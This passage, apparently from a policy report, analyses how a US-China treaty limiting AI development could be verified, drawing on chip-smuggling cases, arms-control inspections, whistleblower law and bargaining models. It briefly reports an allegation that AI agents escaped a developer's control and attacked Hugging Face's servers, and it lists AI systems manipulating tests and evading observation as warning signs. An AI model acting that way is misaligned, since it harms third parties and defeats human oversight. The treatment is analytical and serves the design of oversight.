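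California has also used older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to contain AI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. These are allegations, but the admission attributed to OpenAI matters for any pledge because a law can't make a company report a violation it hasn't noticed, however willing the company and the government are.

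### What Beijing can make its firms do

China's government has more ways to pressure a company, and courts constrain it less. Companies must register generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so registration would reveal little about a secret training run.

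The Communist Party also has branches inside most large firms, and state bodies hold small special stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba that give them a say in how those subsidiaries are run. Regulators can badly hurt a firm that displeases them. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in 2021, reportedly despite official misgivings. Within days regulators removed its app from Chinese app stores, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. The punishment shows how much power Beijing has, but that power did not stop Didi from listing.

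Some of these powers strengthen the second doubt more than they relieve the first. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets. In 2025 American news outlets reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such controls would make it harder for an engineer to leave the country and describe a hidden project, though Beijing may simply want to stop rivals from recruiting or questioning its experts.

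The Chinese government doesn't always know what its scientists are doing. In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese rules. Officials seem to have learned of it from the publicity, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A frontier training run would be harder to hide from the authorities because it needs far more equipment than He's work did. A breach that needed only a small team and existing chips, such as secretly using AI to automate research, would be easier to hide than a training run.

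### Chip smuggling and the Nvidia affair

The American government badly wants to keep the best AI chips out of China, but smugglers still get them there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (17 November 2026) reported that 17 people had been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes alleged routes through seemingly legitimate companies and transit points in Southeast Asia, sometimes with relabelled goods.

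Buyers may be able to put chips within China's reach without smuggling them out of America. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Californian customers of Nvidia with Chinese owners. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), which covered the same investigation, reported that some such firms had leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Chinese ownership doesn't prove that a company broke the law, but these cases show that a company's address is a poor guide to who owns it.

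The case that became a national scandal involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

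In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials suspected the former chief executive of spying for China. Further reports alleged that she had had an affair with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. In testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December, Huang admitted to affairs but denied giving her confidential information or believing that she was a spy (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The public evidence doesn't settle whether she was one, but what happened to the chips matters more for a treaty.

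On 29 October, Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). By December he sounded less sure. He told the senators that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips but wanted "to get to the bottom of this", and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Asked about firms that rent computing power to others, he said that knowing the end users was "a real problem" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

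Five days later, prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of conspiring to divert servers to China, partly for Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The alleged scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

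If the claims about dummy servers are true, counting machines isn't enough to verify an AI limit. An inspector who counted a dummy server as real would leave a real one free for use in a hidden data centre, and the totals would still match. Inspectors would have to test each machine to confirm that it contained working chips. Huang told senators about Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which helps to identify and locate chips, but he also said some customers and countries might refuse it.

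The investigation was also slow. About two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed inquiry and charges that described the company's alleged role. A state three months ahead in AI couldn't wait that long to confirm that a rival's firm had cheated.

None of this shows that Washington helped the smugglers. Anonymous sources quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) said that Nvidia was subpoenaed as a witness and is not the subject of the investigation. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Fifteen security and AI policy experts still want the department to examine whether Nvidia "deliberately blinded itself" to violations, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

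A suspicious foreign government could still find grounds for the second doubt. Huang briefly left his post during the scandal, and he testified that Trump had called him twice in that period. Vice President Vance had offered to let administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. A Chinese official might wonder whether the same administration would report Nvidia, or an equally favoured AI laboratory, for breaking a treaty.

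Outsiders know about the Megaspeed scandal because American prosecutors, senators and reporters talked about it in public, and a comparable failure in China might never come to light. Beijing would therefore be wrong to conclude from the scandal alone that America controls its firms worse than China does.

### Inspecting private chemical plants and drug companies

Governments have let foreign inspectors into private businesses before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors routinely visit civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's territory.

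These inspections raised a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that even workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. The convention's negotiators allowed for such rules by letting a state consider its constitutional duties when it grants access. The Senate went further when it approved the treaty, requiring the government to get a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection. For a routine visit, the government needs an administrative warrant, which mainly requires it to show that it chose the plant under a neutral plan. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

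That second standard could defeat the purpose of a challenge inspection. The accusing state usually asks for one because it has suspicions but no proof, and its best evidence may be secret intelligence that it won't show to an American judge. In 1998 Congress also allowed the president to refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. The president's power to refuse gives other members a reason to doubt Washington's willingness to comply as well as its ability. Routine visits have worked better, and inspectors have been going into American chemical plants since 2000.

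An AI treaty would probably face the same divide. A judge could readily approve scheduled visits to declared data centres, but a search of a private warehouse for hidden chips might require evidence that nobody has. Congress could make this easier by licensing large data centres and making inspection a condition of the licence. Courts have allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, but it is uncertain whether they would include AI.

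The owners' attitude also matters. America's chemical manufacturers helped to design the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the manufacturers' association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

Drug and biotechnology companies had no such incentive to support the inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001. They feared that an inspector could walk out with a valuable microbe or learn how to make a profitable drug. The main association of American drug companies opposed routine visits and wanted inspections only where there was evidence of a violation. The Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect company secrets.

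Washington rejected the protocol to protect its own biodefence work as well as industry. Weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed that government scientists had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available parts and planned to engineer a more dangerous form of anthrax. Officials called the work defensive and legal. A foreign government could reasonably have asked whether Washington was using its companies' secrets as an excuse to protect its own.

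Like drug companies, AI laboratories have secrets that are easy to steal, since thieves can copy a model's weights or a training method as easily as they can copy a microbe. But governments could give the laboratories the chemical industry's incentive to support a treaty by allowing sales of the best chips only to firms in countries that had joined.

### Could not or would not

American officials spent years arguing over Chinese companies that sold missiles and missile parts to countries such as Pakistan and Iran. Beijing promised in the early 1990s to follow the main international guidelines on missile exports. In 2000 it promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published export rules. Washington kept sanctioning Chinese firms for new sales.

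Some outsiders thought Beijing was unable to stop the trade, because China had few export control officials and a fast-growing number of private traders, and many of the goods also had civilian uses. Others thought it was unwilling to, because some of the sellers were large state-owned companies and a government that could track down dissidents could presumably find a trader whose name it had been given.

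The businessman Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, became the favourite example of the second group. American prosecutors accused him of supplying Iran's missile programme from the city of Dalian. The United States repeatedly raised his activities with Beijing, and in 2014 it offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. By then he had stayed in business for years after the first American sanctions.

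A government can credibly say it didn't know about a violation only until someone reports it. Suppose an outsider thinks a government is equally likely to lack control over its firms or to be unwilling to enforce the limits. The outsider expects a government that lacks control to act on 80 per cent of detailed tips, and an unwilling one to act on 20 per cent. If the government ignores one tip, the chance that it is unwilling rises to 80 per cent. If it ignores a second, the chance rises to 94 per cent, assuming it judges each tip separately.

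A later case turned out better. Countries had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found factories using the gas to make insulating foam. Chinese officials questioned the scale of the problem but raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. This looks like weak control followed by real enforcement. It helped that foreigners could measure the gas from outside China and confirm the fall. They couldn't do that for most violations of an AI treaty.

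An AI agreement could make it easier to tell whether a government acted in bad faith or lacked control over a firm. It could require the government to investigate a detailed tip within a fixed time and let the other side see the result. A government that had lacked control could then prove its good faith by acting. But the accuser would have to reveal some of what it knew, and might lose its source.

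### Insiders as a check

Employees can detect both kinds of cheating, but they need to be able to report it to someone who will act. An employee can tell the government if a firm is deceiving it, but has to tell an outsider if the government is part of the deception.

A secret should be harder to keep when more people share it, but fear can make them much less likely to report it. If 500 people work on a forbidden project and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.05 per cent, the figure falls to 22 per cent. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which they won't if they have all just seen a colleague lose his job. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had a staff of tens of thousands and kept its main secrets until 1989.

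American law mostly protects people who report to American officials. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the act, and requires developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed the law's reach, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025). An engineer who noticed an undeclared training run while maintaining servers might not qualify, although the state's general whistleblower law could protect her if the run was illegal.

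A whistleblower would be in more danger if she went to a treaty inspector than if she went to American officials. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or to a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime, but it gives no similar immunity for telling a foreign government or an international body. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among their six ways to verify an AI agreement, so the parties would have to write protection for whistleblowers into the treaty and their own laws. A model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, which Costa Rica circulated at the United Nations in 1997, for example, would both require people to report violations and protect those who did.

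An insider's position can be contested even in an open country. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)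 gives both accounts.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but it could also use that power to remove people who tell evaluators too much. SB 53 wouldn't clearly resolve such a dispute, because it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and a private evaluator is none of these. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, employees at other laboratories may also have become less likely to speak up, and a treaty that relied on insiders would have a higher q than it would have had in September.

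In 2019 China's State Council called for rewards and protection for insiders who report serious violations by companies. This could help Beijing enforce a limit on its own firms, which reduces the first doubt. It doesn't reduce the second, because an engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could be prosecuted for espionage or leaking state secrets. Even warning colleagues can be risky. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for telling fellow doctors about a new illness, which turned out to be Covid-19.

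Open countries also punish people for revealing state secrets. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described its nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. But a prosecution may fail where judges and reporters have some independence. In 1992 the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that Moscow had kept developing new nerve agents while it negotiated the ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him and tried him in secret, then dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad. He could speak because Russia had briefly become more open, and states in a treaty can't count on that happening again.

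American insiders would therefore probably reveal more to Beijing than Chinese insiders would to Washington, even if both governments signed the same whistleblower clause. The United States could reasonably ask for more in return, such as private interviews with Chinese laboratory staff outside China, with their families free to travel too. Beijing would probably see this arrangement as an invitation for the staff to defect.

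## Bargaining between states with different demands

Two governments can agree on limits for AI and still disagree about how much each may see of the other's work. If the minimum access one state requires exceeds the most the other will allow, negotiators have to lower that minimum or raise that limit.

### The bargaining range

The simplest measure of access is the share of cheating attempts it would catch. A state with a tolerance of 0.2 needs checks that catch 80 per cent. Suppose its rival gains 1 from the treaty, and every ten percentage points of detection expose secrets the rival values at 0.15. Leaving aside its own fear of being cheated, the rival would accept no more than about 67 per cent, because beyond that the secrets would be worth more to it than the treaty. This is less than the first state needs, so the two sides have no deal.

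A side payment worth 0.2 would bring the rival up to 80 per cent. A redesigned inspection that cut the cost of each ten points from 0.15 to 0.125 would do the same.

The demanding state's minimum can move as well. The table uses the rule q* = g/(p · h), with p at 0.5:

| What the demanding state is offered | g | h | Tolerance | Share of attempts the checks must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original treaty | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 80% |
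| The treaty plus a side payment worth 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A small first step with little at stake | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A small first step with nearly as much at stake | 0.4 | 8 | 0.1 | 90% |

The last two rows concern phasing, which splits an agreement into steps. Phasing raises a state's tolerance only if the harm from cheating shrinks faster than the state's benefit from the agreement. A one-year trial pause in training might give a state little of the full treaty's benefit, yet let a rival that cheated all year gain most of what it could by cheating on the full treaty. The trial would then need stricter checks than the full treaty.

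A benefit that may not last is also worth less. If a government sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival's next leader will cancel a benefit worth 1, it should value that benefit at 0.5, so the benefit raises its tolerance only to 0.3.

### Reciprocity in the missile talks

The American–Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles began in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel 572 missiles planned for Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of that class, which were already in place. The Soviet Union offered only to reduce its missiles in Europe and was unwilling to let inspectors into its territory. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as the first of the new American missiles arrived.

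When talks resumed in March 1985, the United States had deployed missiles it could trade, and the Soviet Union was becoming willing to give more access. Egel and Vaynman recount that Soviet leaders had once feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own people doubt the Soviet system, but reassessed their need for secrecy in the mid-1980s. At a conference in Stockholm in September 1986, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of military activities on its soil.

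In March 1987 the United States was still asking to inspect suspected sites almost anywhere at short notice, and Soviet officials now wanted the same right at private factories and at American bases in allied countries. The United States dropped its demand in August because it had decided that it couldn't accept such inspections itself.

The administration's official reason was that Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed in July to scrap these missiles worldwide, which made checking easier. This reason had some merit. Under a total ban, one photograph of a banned missile is enough to prove a violation, and a state can't openly test its hidden missiles or train crews to fire them. A total ban can also make a few hidden weapons more valuable, but here they would have added little to either side's arsenal, since both kept thousands of long-range warheads. But American officials' fear of Soviet visitors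 also mattered.

The treaty of December 1987 let each side inspect the other's declared sites at short notice 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and 10 times a year for the last five. Inspectors also permanently monitored one missile plant in each country. Banned SS-20 missiles and permitted SS-25s looked alike from outside but carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no comparable measurement can reveal that a system is dangerous before it does harm. A cap on computing power partly avoids that problem because inspectors can count chips.

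The INF Treaty set equal terms, but the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. Egel and Vaynman think negotiators insist too much on symmetry, and they urge the United States to consider deals in which each side gives up something different.

A good test of a demand is still whether the state making it would accept the same demand in return. While Moscow was certain to refuse, American officials could ask for unlimited inspections at no risk. Once Moscow might accept, they had to work out what they needed. Before Washington asks for inspectors in every DeepSeek office, it should therefore decide whether it would let Chinese inspectors into every OpenAI office. If it would not, the demand is either a bluff or a way of preventing a deal.

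### Phasing and the Iran deal

In its nuclear agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and gave inspectors access in return for relief from economic sanctions. The parties first tried the exchange on a small scale. Under an interim deal of November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants, while the powers released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in instalments. Neither side risked much, because either could have quickly returned to its old policy.

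The full agreement followed in July 2015. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The main sanctions ended only in January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency had confirmed these steps. The limits on centrifuges mostly ran for 10 years and those on the uranium stockpile for 15, while inspectors could monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines for 25.

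If Iran refused to let inspectors visit a suspicious site, the two sides had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, an eight-member commission had a week to decide, by five votes, what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics complained that these 24 days gave Iran time to clean up the site. That delay would matter less for uranium, which leaves lasting traces, than for an AI model, which a technician can copy elsewhere in hours.

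The agreement also had a graduated penalty. Any of the powers could start a process that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto could block that vote. Egel and Vaynman praise this "snapback" because it let the powers punish Iran without leaving the agreement and let Iran regain sanctions relief by correcting the violation.

In May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and reimposed American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected to the deal's expiry dates and to its omission of Iran's missiles and support for armed groups. Better detection would not have addressed these objections. President Obama had not submitted the agreement as a treaty because he had no prospect of winning two-thirds of the Senate, so his successor could leave it without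 anyone else's approval.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it ended the extra inspections. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and the United Nations sanctions returned that September.

Iran could end inspectors' access, but it couldn't take back what they had already learned. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to make the attacks possible. The public record doesn't show whether inspection data helped to choose the targets, but the suspicion alone gives other states a reason to allow less access. The risk is worse for an AI laboratory, because an inspector's own country can use a training method he learns there.

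A Chinese negotiator could also conclude that any benefit Trump grants on his own authority could end with his term. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse but also harder to obtain.

### Who decides on an inspection

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year under a nuclear test ban. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 avoids that dispute by having a council of 51 member states vote on each inspection request, with 30 votes needed for approval.

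The requirement of 30 votes to approve an inspection was a compromise. The United States and its allies had wanted an inspection to go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. China, which feared that others would use inspections to harass and spy, wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, to approve one. The chairman of the talks proposed a simple majority of 26. American and Chinese negotiators settled on 30 in August 1996.

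Small changes in such a voting threshold can greatly affect a request's chance of passing. If each member independently had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, a request would have more than a 90 per cent chance of reaching 26 votes, a little over 60 per cent of reaching 30, and about 20 per cent of reaching 34. But governments vote in blocs, so alliances would matter more than this arithmetic. North America and Western Europe have 10 seats and Eastern Europe has 7, so even if all 17 members agreed, they would need 13 votes from other regions to reach 30.

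The compromise helped persuade both Washington and Beijing to sign, but nobody knows whether it would work in practice, because neither has ratified the treaty and it has never taken effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention does the opposite and lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it, though no member has ever requested such an inspection.

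A treaty between two rivals has no neutral majority to appeal to. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of itself. The procedure is otherwise strict, since a state has to open the site within 24 hours and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

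The veto would probably make these inspections useless against the two states that matter most. Two parties would do better with the rule in the 1987 missile treaty, which gave each side a fixed number of visits that did not need the other's approval. An AI treaty could give each side, say, five automatic visits a year to suspected sites and require joint approval for more. The state that feared spying would know in advance how many visits it had to accept, and the suspicious state could make those visits without having to persuade anyone.

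### Managed access

Negotiators can also limit what inspectors see once they arrive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for managed access, the host of a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether banned substances are present, and let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

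The idea draws heavily on experience with chemical weapons. In 1984 the United States proposed a nearly unlimited right to inspect for them. Britain then held practice inspections at its own military sites, including very secret ones, and concluded that site managers could protect most secrets if they prepared. By 1991 the United States had dropped its proposal and supported managed access.

Random selection is better at catching large violations than small ones. If inspectors choose 20 of a site's 100 rooms, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding something hidden in a single room, but about a 90 per cent chance if the violation needs ten rooms. A big training run needs thousands of chips working together, so inspectors could learn a lot about one from a random sample of a data centre's machines. They could easily miss a small experiment in automated AI research.

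For AI, equipment could provide much of the protection for an inspected state's secrets. Daley's essay in War on the Rocks describes chips that would use cryptography to attest to how their owner had used them without disclosing the training process. The inspected state would still worry that such a chip revealed more than its designers admitted, and the other side would worry that it had been altered, so neither would trust equipment that the other had built alone.

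The November 2026 paper by Shih and colleagues, whose authors are American, Chinese and European, examines how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both trust. It starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "these 5,000 chips did not take part in a training run above the agreed size". "This laboratory is developing AI safely" is too broad to check. A narrow claim also makes clear what the host may conceal.

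States can begin joint research before they have a treaty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of safety work by how far cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It finds verification mechanisms and shared protocols among the more suitable areas. American and Soviet scientists set a precedent in 1988, when they carried out joint experiments at each other's nuclear test sites. According to Egel and Vaynman, these experiments led both governments to new conclusions about what their instruments could measure. Such work can lower the minimum access that the demanding state will accept, by showing that less is enough, and raise the maximum that the other state will allow, by showing that the equipment does not collect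 secret information.

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules on its own companies, and what either should do after detecting a violation.

### Chips as payment

Advanced chips look like the obvious side payment, because China has too few of them and the United States controls the supply. So far, Washington has sold access to them for money. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after first asking for 20. That December it approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported that Beijing planned to limit purchases of some approved chips and exclude them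 from its subsidy programmes.

A state cannot bargain with a concession it has already made. If Washington had wanted Chinese inspections in return for the H200, it should have asked for them before approving the sales. The new restrictions of November 2026 give Washington something to offer again, though Beijing may see lifting them as restoring access it had already secured.

North Korea shows how the order of steps can go wrong. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium programme and received fuel oil each year, but it could delay inspections of its past activities until work on two promised reactors was well advanced. The reactors fell years behind schedule, so the inspections never came due. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the agreement collapsed. The United States had also been late with some of its own deliveries. In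 return for the aid, North Korea had frozen work at known sites, which was valuable while it lasted, but had allowed very little access anywhere else.

The larger problem is that chips help the recipient build better AI. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much computing power as China, and warns that selling China half as many chips as are sold in the United States would give it a major boost. If the ratio were 10 to 1, and American companies then doubled their stock while China bought half as many chips as they did, the ratio would fall to 20 to 6, or about 3.3 to 1.

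Such a payment has opposing effects on the range. It could raise China's g from 1 to 2 and so double its tolerance. But the chips could also erode the American lead and so raise the United States' h. If h rose from 5 to 8 with g at 1, American tolerance would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, and the United States would need more access than before the payment.

A May commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Washington should reject any trade of "chips for safety", and that a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. It instead recommends a conversation about extreme risks that both sides already want to manage. This is persuasive if China would commit only to a vague promise to invest in safety, but less so if it would commit to giving access to data centres, which Washington can't get through conversation.

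AI Frontiers suggests selling only chips that match the performance of China's own widely available ones. That would limit the damage but make the offer less attractive, and China might have little interest in chips no better than those it can make. The H200, by comparison, has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C.

Another possibility is to sell chips that come with some verification. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and look for methods that exporters and officials could introduce in about a year. They focus on export controls but think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. Under such a sale, China would agree to leave the chips it bought open to checks.

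Beijing may not accept payment in chips that an American company could disable remotely. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that by late September it had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips. Beijing would value chips with a remote switch less because Washington could disable them later, but without the switch, Washington could not recover the payment if China cheated. Renting China computing power by the month, in a third country that both sides trusted, would leave less at stake at any moment, but China would never own the hardware.

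### Threatening to throttle trade

Goldstein and Salib propose that Washington push China to accept a mutual slowdown by threatening to sharply restrict trade with it, rather than by paying it. They published their plan in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slower pace.

In the bookkeeping rule, a threat raises g by making it worse for a state to have no treaty. If a slowdown is worth only 0.4 to China and h is 10, China's tolerance is 0.08. If refusing the treaty would also lose China trade worth 0.6, g rises to 1 and its tolerance rises to 0.2. Unlike giving China chips, the threat doesn't speed up Chinese AI, and if it works, the United States never has to carry it out.

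China has to believe the threat, though. If Beijing sees only a 30 per cent chance that Washington would follow through, g rises to 0.58 and Beijing's tolerance to about 0.12. Recent history gives it some reason for doubt. In 2025 both countries raised trade barriers and then negotiated them down, partly because China could restrict its exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reported that by the end of that year the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage, for fear of upsetting the truce. The chip restrictions of November 2026 suggest that Washington has since become bolder, but they concerned only one product, and a general cut in trade would hurt many more Americans.

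A threat could also confirm the Chinese belief that a slowdown is a form of containment. If it raised Beijing's estimate of the probability that the United States would cheat from 0.5 to 0.8, Chinese tolerance would be only 0.125 even with g at 1, and most of the benefit would be lost. A state that signs under pressure also has a strong incentive to give inspectors as little as the text allows.

People who favour pressure also disagree about what it can achieve. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends combining maximum pressure with a narrow dialogue, but says China is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to promise in 2024 that humans would control nuclear weapons.

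Throttling would probably work best as a penalty written into a treaty, like the sanctions that the powers could restore against Iran. China would know in advance what would trigger it and how to end it, and the treaty could let Beijing impose an equivalent penalty. Using the same threat to get China to sign would add more to the suspicion that makes verification necessary.

### Warning signs and brakes

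Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries agree on when to slow AI development instead of trying to agree on how fast it should move. They would choose early warning signs in advance. When those signs showed that developers were approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached that capability.

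She gives five examples of such signs: rapid growth in research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber skills, unusual increases in computing power, and practices that make increasingly autonomous systems harder for people to observe.

This bargain is attractive because governments can accept it without agreeing on how decisive AI will be. A government that doubts the danger gives up little by signing, because it expects the limits never to take effect, while one that fears the danger gets limits when it most wants them.

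Only one of the five signs, a jump in computing power, is partly visible from outside. The rest appear first inside a laboratory, which has more to gain from staying silent the more it has to report. Its government may also be tempted to stay silent, since a pause would stop it just short of a capability that its rival lacks. The pact would therefore need intrusive access from the first day, well before either side benefited from any limits, which reverses the order of a phased deal.

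Negotiators would also have to decide how many signs should trigger braking. If one were enough, and each of the five had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the two countries would have about a 23 per cent chance of braking unnecessarily in any given year. Requiring two signs at once would reduce that chance to about 2 per cent, but the countries might brake too late.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that states have a strategic reason to comply, which is the lenient standard of deterrence. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Its members review one another, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which banks then treat with caution. This pressure has led many smaller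 states to change their laws. It would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because few governments or companies could avoid dealing with either.

### A staged plan

Scher and colleagues also describe how the two countries might work up to a full halt in five stages. They call this a hypothetical path and not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
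|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification |
| 2 | Set up secure channels, give notice of major training runs, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems |
| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test ways to verify what chips are doing |
| 4 | Bring the full agreement into force |
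| 5 | Use the time gained to work out how to develop superintelligence safely |

By December 2026 the two governments had a dialogue, a channel for incidents and an unverified pledge about military AI, which are parts of the first two stages. Others have suggested similarly modest next steps. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary from July, for instance, recommends that they share information about emerging threats and methods of testing for dangerous capabilities.

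The early stages are sound under the rule for phasing, with one exception. They bring little benefit, but a cheater would also gain little from them. The exception is the second stage's yearly report, which would include the locations and capacities of data centres. If the talks then failed, each side would still have a list of the other's most important sites. Chinese officials would reveal more than their counterparts because they currently hide more. Moving the location data to the third stage, or starting with totals for each country, would reduce this risk.

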